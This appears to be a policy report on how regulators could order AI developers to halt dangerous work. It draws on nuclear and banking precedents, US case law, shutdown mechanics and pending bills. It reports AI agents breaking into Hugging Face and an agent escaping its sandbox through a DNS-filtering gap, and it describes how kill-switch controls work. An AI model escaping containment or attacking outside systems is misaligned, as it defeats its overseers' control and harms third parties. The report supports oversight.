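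The NRC never brought a case to remove either executive. It had made its approval a condition of restarting, and the company concluded that it would not get this with the same people in charge. The commissioners agreed to a restart in April 1989, two years after the order. Unit 2 then returned to full power in stages, each needing the NRC's agreement, and Unit 3 restarted late that year.

Of all the bank and nuclear cases, the Peach Bottom order is probably the closest match to a solvent AI developer with dangerous habits. The evidence concerned what workers did on shift, which is similar to the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June 2026 to let a cybersecurity test continue. NRC inspectors based at the plant failed to notice that workers had been sleeping on the night shift for months, and the agency acted only after somebody told it. An AI regulator with staff inside a developer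 would also need a confidential way for employees to report problems.

### Davis-Besse: an order that stayed in a drawer

In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, pressure could blow the nozzle out and the reactor would lose cooling water. That August the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

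In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. FirstEnergy opposed the order, offered extra precautions and proposed shutting down earlier than it had first wanted. The staff accepted 16 February. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that corrosion had eaten through the steel around it.

Nobody at the NRC had known about the hole, so the draft order was better justified than its drafters realised. A later NRC analysis estimated that the thin lining could have held for another 2 to 13 months of operation. The delay caused no accident, but if the lining could have held for only 2 more months, running the plant until the end of March, as FirstEnergy originally asked, would have left only a couple of weeks to spare.

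Two investigations criticised the decision. The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the NRC had made it largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the NRC had informally come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when the legal question was whether the NRC still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's judgment that the plant could safely run until February.

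The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reached a similar conclusion in 2004. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so its staff borrowed guidance meant for operators that want to change their licences. They did not always follow it and mostly failed to record how they had applied it. Their estimate of the risk was too low, but still above the level the agency normally accepts.

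The NRC had enough legal authority, since the regulation allows an order over potentially hazardous conditions, but there was no agreed answer to how much evidence is enough. At Peach Bottom, the problem was sleeping operators, which was easy to understand and hard to defend. At Davis-Besse, the staff had to infer a hidden danger from cracks at other plants while the company supplied reassuring calculations, some of them based on false information about earlier inspections. Most disputes with an AI developer would be more like Davis-Besse, because the danger usually lies in what a model might do next.

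An AI regulator could avoid some of this by deciding in advance what happens if evidence is missing. For example, if a developer cannot show by a set date that its agents cannot reach the internet, the tests stop on that date. The NRC's request of August 2001 was close to this, but the date was negotiable in practice. FirstEnergy did not gain from the delay. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years, at a cost of more than $600 million, and the NRC fined the company $5.45 million.

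### What "shut down" means for an AI developer

A reactor has a fairly clear off state. Control rods drop into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the crew has to keep cooling it.

Shutting down an AI developer means stopping several activities, each of which leaves something dangerous behind. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between restrictions on training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (later training that adjusts the model). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting the most dangerous AI development. An order against a single company needs a slightly different division, because the company runs models for itself and for customers, and other firms may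 hold copies.

| What to stop | Who can do it | How fast | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, or the owner of the data centre | Minutes | Saved weights, and every model the company has already trained |
| Internal agents | The developer's infrastructure or security staff | Under a minute after a decision, in the best current system | Programs the agents have started, passwords they have taken and accounts they control elsewhere |
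| Customer access | The developer, and cloud companies that resell the model | Hours | The company's own use of the model |
| Copies elsewhere | Cloud partners, police or foreign governments | Hours at a known data centre, possibly never for a stolen or published copy | Any copy that nobody has found |

A developer can stop a training run without losing much work, because it saves the weights at regular intervals in case a machine fails. But those saved weights remain after the run stops, so stopping achieves little if the company already has a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues point out that rules about training become less relevant at that stage and that officials would have to concentrate on inference. Reinforcement learning complicates this because models practise tasks with real tools during training, so a model can break into someone else's computer while it is still being trained.

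If a developer refuses to stop, the owner of the data centre can cut off its machines. Barnett and colleagues gave control at the data centre their highest rating for technical readiness, and gave their lowest to controls inside the chips and monitoring by software. They called these ratings preliminary, and developers have built better software since. Cutting off a whole building would still be crude, because other users, such as a hospital, may depend on the same machines.

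OpenAI's internal agents would have been the right target for an order on 27 June 2026, but halting them one job at a time might have failed. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages during the incident and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the later investigation that Perez cites. Staff could have left hundreds of agents running, with a message board for passing on what the stopped ones had learned.

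A developer can withdraw a model from customers worldwide within hours, as Anthropic did in June, and still run it inside the company. If security teams rely on a reckless developer's product to defend their networks, a regulator may have to let them keep using it for a few weeks while they find a replacement.

A developer can ask its cloud partners to delete a model, but it cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or that it has published. Barnett and colleagues think it is relatively straightforward to shut down a model that runs only in data centres, but they doubt that anybody could shut down one that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either could kill people, so protecting the weights beforehand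 is far more valuable than any power to track down copies afterwards.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work. Both pauses were voluntary, but they are the best evidence so far of what a partial shutdown involves at a frontier developer.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI was also cautious because it thought Astra, an upcoming model, might have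 reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework.

Under a rule set in the August announcement, monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the opposite of what happened at Davis-Besse. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to cut it back.

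The rule soon applied to a real case. On 20 September an agent was practising a search task in an environment that was supposed to contain only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

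Detection worked far better than in May and June, when OpenAI's staff took weeks to connect the warning signs. But the August rule allowed 30 minutes for a decision, and the stop took about five times as long, even though a person had seen the alert. This agent only consulted a chatbot, but one breaking into a company could have done a lot of damage in that time.

On 25 September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided to begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one. Work could resume once the company had confirmed the repair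 and done more adversarial testing. The pause ended on 1 October.

Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's agreement before it could restart Peach Bottom, whereas OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. The six days after the announcement may have been enough to close a gap in a filter, but outsiders had no say in that judgment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It used nuclear power and aviation as models but admitted that AI developers would struggle to be as rigorous.

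### The 35-second halt

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop, a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to its *Control Room*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, lists the system among its safeguards, along with training models without live internet access. If a model reaches the internet anyway, monitoring should stop the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

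A model needs permission from Control Room each time a job asks it for more output. To stop a job, the system marks it as ended, and the next request fails. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains that the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the machines keep a temporary record of earlier permissions, and that OpenAI hopes to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all requests fail until it is working again, so an agent cannot keep itself running by disabling it. The system covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Customer products have a separate way to take a model offline.

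The 35 seconds start only when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. On 20 September, a person acknowledged the alert about 18 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. If the Control Room had been working and that person had immediately decided to stop the job, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes, nearly all of it before the 35 seconds began. On 27 June, the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, so a faster switch would have made no difference. A regulator could decide to stop a job itself if it had the right to call a duty officer at the company who must press the button on request.

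Halting a model's output does not undo its earlier actions. If an agent has already started a program on another company's server, that program keeps running without further output from the model. A halt order should therefore also require the developer to search for such programs, cancel any passwords the agents obtained and warn the owners of affected systems.

### Korea's emergency shutdown and the case for drills

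South Korean law allows an "emergency shutdown" of a class of digital services broad enough to include AI, under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Perez found that the provision works only if a government agency requests a shutdown. Such a law would not have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, because no agency knew about the attack in time to make a request. Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI identified its agents as the source only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A company that sees its own agents break out should have to stop them without waiting for a request.

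Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation could resume. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but does not settle who may order a deployer to suspend such a system, or on what evidence.

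According to Perez, a power to halt operations is usable only if it is clear what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The NRC's rules clearly establish who has the authority, but Davis-Besse showed how much trouble an agency can have deciding what evidence is enough. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic had the technical means to switch the model off, but the company and the government disagreed about the other three points.

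Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. That figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because incident databases seldom include systems that were stopped before they did harm. The difference between types of incident is more informative. For fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, someone could usually have intervened but lacked clear authority, while for physical harms and AI agents, the technical means were more often missing. If this difference is real, a statute that gives officials the power to halt AI agents, as some pending bills in Congress would, may achieve little unless it also requires developers to build and maintain the technical means to halt them.

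In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and operators stopped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the automatic system had also failed three days before. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other plants to check the parts responsible and later required many plants to install independent backups. Reactor operators must also test their shutdown equipment on a schedule and close the plant if the equipment stays out of order for too long.

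A developer could have a similar duty. Several times a year, an inspector would pick a running job without warning, call the duty officer and time how long the model's output took to stop. The inspector would then look for programs the agents had left running and for jobs missing from the central system. The last check matters because a switch that stops everything when it breaks will sometimes interrupt harmless research, and frustrated engineers may quietly move their work outside it. A developer that failed the drill would have to stop running that type of job until it passed. The drill would disrupt little work, since most jobs could restart from their last saved point. It might have exposed OpenAI's faulty automatic shutdown before 20 September.

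## Making an order survive in court

A wealthy developer that receives a shutdown order can have lawyers in court the same day and afford to fight for years. Its lawyers will first ask which statute authorised the order. In April 1952 President Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of the country's steel mills from solvent companies to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. An official who seized an AI developer without a statute would probably lose for the same reason. If Congress has passed such a statute, the developer's main arguments will be constitutional.

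### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process. Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government acts, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions.

In 1946 a federal regulator put a conservator in charge of a savings association in Long Beach, California, without a hearing, accusing its managers of running it unlawfully and unsafely. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) the Supreme Court called this "a drastic procedure" but accepted it. The Court reasoned that a long public investigation could destroy customers' confidence in a bank, so regulators had traditionally acted before holding a hearing. The association had also accepted the regulator's powers when it took its federal charter.

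*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) concerned a law that required inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The law defined this as a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine's permit area before the operator could correct it. The Court held that such an emergency justified acting before a hearing, and that the definition was specific enough to limit inspectors' discretion. An operator could also ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

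In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the FDIC had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. He could get a hearing within 30 days of asking and a decision within another 60 days. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this delay because the indictment gave "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted".

Taken together, the three cases suggest that an official can act before a hearing if:

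- waiting would expose the public to serious harm
- the law defines that harm specifically enough to limit the official's discretion
- independent evidence supports the facts
- a hearing and a decision follow soon afterwards

A developer's lawyers would reply that *Fahey* depends on the history of banking. AI developers have no federal charter, and an investigation does not make their customers rush to withdraw money. This argument is strong against *Fahey* but weak against *Hodel*, which involved physical danger to outsiders and a federal law only four years old. An AI regulator would also need a substitute for the indictment in *Mallen*. The company's own security alerts would be good evidence because the regulator did not produce them.

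The developer's best argument will often be that there was no emergency. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that the government must normally warn a company before giving it such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing. The government can skip these steps only if it shows a particular need for urgency. The appeals court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place in the meantime, so a procedural mistake does not always cancel an order.

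### The agency as judge

Once an agency opens a case before its own administrative law judge, the developer may sue to stop the proceeding. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), Axon argued that the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutionally acting as both prosecutor and judge. The Supreme Court held that Axon could take that claim to a federal district court without first going through the agency's hearing. It did not decide whether the claim was correct.

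Bank law makes this harder, because section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars courts from interfering with most pending cases. In *Burgess v. Whang* (2025), a federal appeals court applied that bar despite *Axon* and threw out an injunction that had protected a former Texas bank executive from an FDIC hearing over a proposed fine and ban. An AI law without a similar clause would let a developer delay its hearing while it challenged the agency's structure.

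The right to a jury matters more for fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they were entitled to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled the fraud claims that juries have heard for centuries. The Court kept an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters, such as immigration and customs duties, that Congress can leave to agencies.

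In *Ortega v. OCC* (2025), the appeals court that decided *Burgess* held that the exception covers fines against national bankers, relying on the long history of federal control over national banks. A frontier developer could answer that its industry has no such history, and that a charge of failing to act as a prudent developer closely resembles negligence, which juries also traditionally decide. The government's best reply is *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for breaking technical safety rules that had no equivalent in common law. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it.

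Orders to stop a practice are more likely than fines to survive in court, because they resemble injunctions, which judges have always issued without juries. The same is probably true of bans. An AI regulator could therefore issue stop orders itself and go to a district court for fines.

### Compensation for the owners

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Banks have usually lost such claims. In 1985 the Comptroller of the Currency closed Golden Pacific National Bank in New York after examiners found investment certificates that the bank had not recorded as debts. Its parent company insisted that the bank had been solvent and asked for compensation. An appeals court rejected the claim in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), reasoning that the owners had chosen to enter a closely regulated business in which the government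 could seize a bank, so they could not reasonably expect payment when it did.

A developer that built its models without a licence or a supervisor never chose to enter a regulated industry. It could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it made growers hand over, even though the growers sold raisins in a regulated market. Trade secrets also count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and a model's weights can be very valuable trade secrets.

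A takings claim is weaker against an order that only stops a dangerous activity, because the company keeps its property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building did not automatically require compensation. A developer ordered to end one cybersecurity test would probably get nothing, but it would have a much better case if the government gave its weights to a competitor or put its whole business under a conservator. Compensation would not undo the takeover, but an award of even a tenth of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading would cost taxpayers $175 billion.

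Congress can reduce this risk by legislating early. In *Monsanto* the company had a claim over data it gave the government under a promise of confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after the law allowed disclosure. Similarly, a developer that trains a model after Congress has authorised takeovers will find it harder to argue that a takeover was unforeseeable.

### Whether a model is speech

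In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program covered by export rules. An appeals panel held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that requiring him to get a licence first was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling is not binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a different appeals court agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what code does. The court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

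Developers can argue that weights record many decisions about what a model should say. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which the company's chief science officer calls "a set of normative principles". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression, and training a model to prefer some answers to others is arguably similar.

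The government would answer that people use weights to run a model, not to learn Anthropic's views, and that a model breaking into a network is conduct rather than speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that the constitutional answer might differ where an AI system makes the choices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

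Whether an order survives a free-speech challenge probably depends on what it restricts. An order to halt a test or disconnect agents from the internet has little to do with expression. A ban on publishing weights is harder to defend, especially if researchers want to study them. An order telling a developer which opinions or subjects its model must avoid would be the hardest to defend, because it targets the content of the model's answers.

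### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials can also use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic has accused the Defense Department of doing this in a dispute where the company wanted tighter limits on its model than the government did.

The department used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet reliably choose and attack targets without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The department objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations.

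On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company both as a danger to national security and as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with it.

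Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic challenged one designation in a San Francisco district court. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit.

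### The August ruling

On 27 August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. Its author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official.

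Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the department tests each version and decides when to install it. Lin found that giving Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand would have cleared up the original misunderstanding, and that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping this step.

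That left a lack of trust. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that Michael would have written this to a company he really considered a saboteur.

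The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that an open disagreement over contract terms does not qualify. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The department remained free to buy its AI from another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit case, thinks the ruling gives too little weight to a real military problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does not explain why contractors should have to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

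### The September ruling and the request for rehearing

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

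The 2018 Act applies to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that this requires no bad motive, since the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their view, Anthropic met the definition by training restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given less weight to the main example of such refusals. In that case, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

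The majority's reasoning on retaliation, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

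The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It called any error harmless because the department disclosed its evidence on 19 March, let Anthropic respond and rejected its objections in June. It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of looking for a narrower option by examining every contractor's use of Claude.

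Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the Act lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The difference between the statutes explains part of the conflict, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute before her. But the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events. The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the department, but it does not explain why Michael counted press statements as a security risk. Lin's account explains that better, though she was also reviewing the announcements of 27 February, which were much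 more openly punitive than the formal papers.

The majority's reading of the statute may matter more for AI safety than the dispute over motive. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can "deny" a function its user wants, so a supply chain law could punish a developer for a precaution that a safety regulator might require.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in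 the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the ruling stood.

### What to write down before signing

Courts generally judge an order by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it, so lawyers can do little to fix an inadequate file later. The table shows what a file could have contained if Congress had given a regulator power to stop OpenAI's cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026. The last column shows where Lin faulted the Pentagon or where the Pentagon's approach caused trouble.

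| Part of the record | File for the OpenAI test | The Pentagon's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Agents with strong hacking abilities have administrator rights over a server and are moving through the network. They could reach outside systems before a hearing | The main finding assumed remote access that Anthropic did not have |
| Evidence | The security alert, copies of the logs, an assessment by an engineer with no other dealings with OpenAI, and the company's reply, even if it had only two hours to give one | The contract negotiator wrote the only analysis |
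| Narrower options | Isolating the server or removing the agents' passwords, with the reason neither is enough while staff do not know what else the agents control | A standard sentence said nothing less intrusive was available, without discussing any alternative |
| Expiry | The order ends after 30 days unless the regulator holds a hearing and renews it | The exclusion had no end date |
| Appeal | The order names one court, gives a deadline for seeking a stay, as bank law does, and comes with the evidence | Two statutes led to two courts and opposite results, and Anthropic first saw the evidence 15 days after the notice |

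The regulator should write the findings before anyone announces the decision. Hegseth's post gave Anthropic some of its best evidence, and because the paperwork came afterwards, it looked like an attempt to justify a choice he had already made. Officials should also avoid public remarks about the company's politics and keep any contract negotiations with it away from the people preparing the order.

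The file should also explain how the regulator has treated other developers with the same problem. Anthropic's tests had also led to unauthorised access, so a regulator that stopped only OpenAI's tests would need a reason unrelated to which company the government preferred.

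## Writing a statute for AI developers

No US statute lets an official order an AI developer to stop a dangerous internal practice, however carefully the official documents the case. The government has restricted models anyway. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) described the Trump administration as regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. Since July, members of Congress have proposed several laws that would give such decisions a legal basis, but none had passed by early December.

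### The proposals

The table compares five bills with the Atlantic Council's proposals for reform after the June order against Anthropic. The last column gives the closest existing form of regulation.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Target | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An AI system can cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The system | Immediately effective nuclear order |
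| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Development, release or internal use of a named model | Immediately effective nuclear order |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger, for emergency orders; an unacceptable danger, for blocking a release | Commerce secretary | A model, and the pace of development | Bank examiners on site, with nuclear-style safety standards |
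| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The release | Nuclear licence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Congress, in the Act itself | The practice of building such systems | None, since it is a prohibition |
| Atlantic Council | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Commerce's testing body, CAISI, makes the finding and its export bureau, BIS, enforces it | Public access to a model on sale | Sanctions and foreign investment law |

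Two House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Its trigger depends on what a system can do, regardless of the company's precautions, so a secretary could argue that almost any frontier model qualifies.

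The FRONTIER Act went to committee the same day, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since revised it. The other, Jay Obernolte, is still talking to her but has not signed on to the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three serious bills now proposed, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

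The other two are newer. Three House members, one of them a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week. All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

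Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise systems already in use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

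The Senate has moved more slowly than reports in the autumn suggested. On 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce a bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft, which would have given developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the serious bills. A separate bill for an AI Safety Board stalled on 29 September, the day the president and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

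The July FRONTIER Act contains no power to remove an executive or appoint a conservator, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in the other two leading bills. But under the Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. Like the nuclear rule on deliberate misconduct, this penalty would apply to a sincere but reckless chief executive only after the government had issued an order.

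### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out an emergency power in detail. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

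- help with a weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

The Commerce secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order would bind the developer on delivery and last up to 45 days. Within ten days the developer could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would need full written findings and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time on new findings.

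This power would have suited the two cases of summer 2026 much better than export law did. The secretary could restrict a model unless specified safeguards were in place, so an order could have kept Fable 5 off the market only until Anthropic installed a classifier against the reported jailbreak. The power also covers internal use, such as the cybersecurity test at OpenAI. An order would apply to the company's affiliates and to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs.

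But the threshold for using the power is so high that the secretary might not have met it in either case. Weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, which makes it hard to argue that the jailbreak gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere. To stop OpenAI's test on 27 June, the secretary would have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on catastrophic risk.

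A lower threshold for smaller measures would solve much of this problem. The statute could let the secretary pause one test for a week if there is a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious harm to outsiders, and keep the catastrophic standard for suspending a whole model. It should also allow an order to name a practice. Under the July text, an order applies to named models and those derived from them, so if a developer that trains carelessly started a new model from scratch, the secretary would need another order.

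Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A provisional order served on Anthropic on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July without a judge looking at the evidence, and the real order lasted only nineteen days. Giving developers the same right banks have to go to federal court within ten days would place little burden on the government, because the order could stay in force while the judge considered it.

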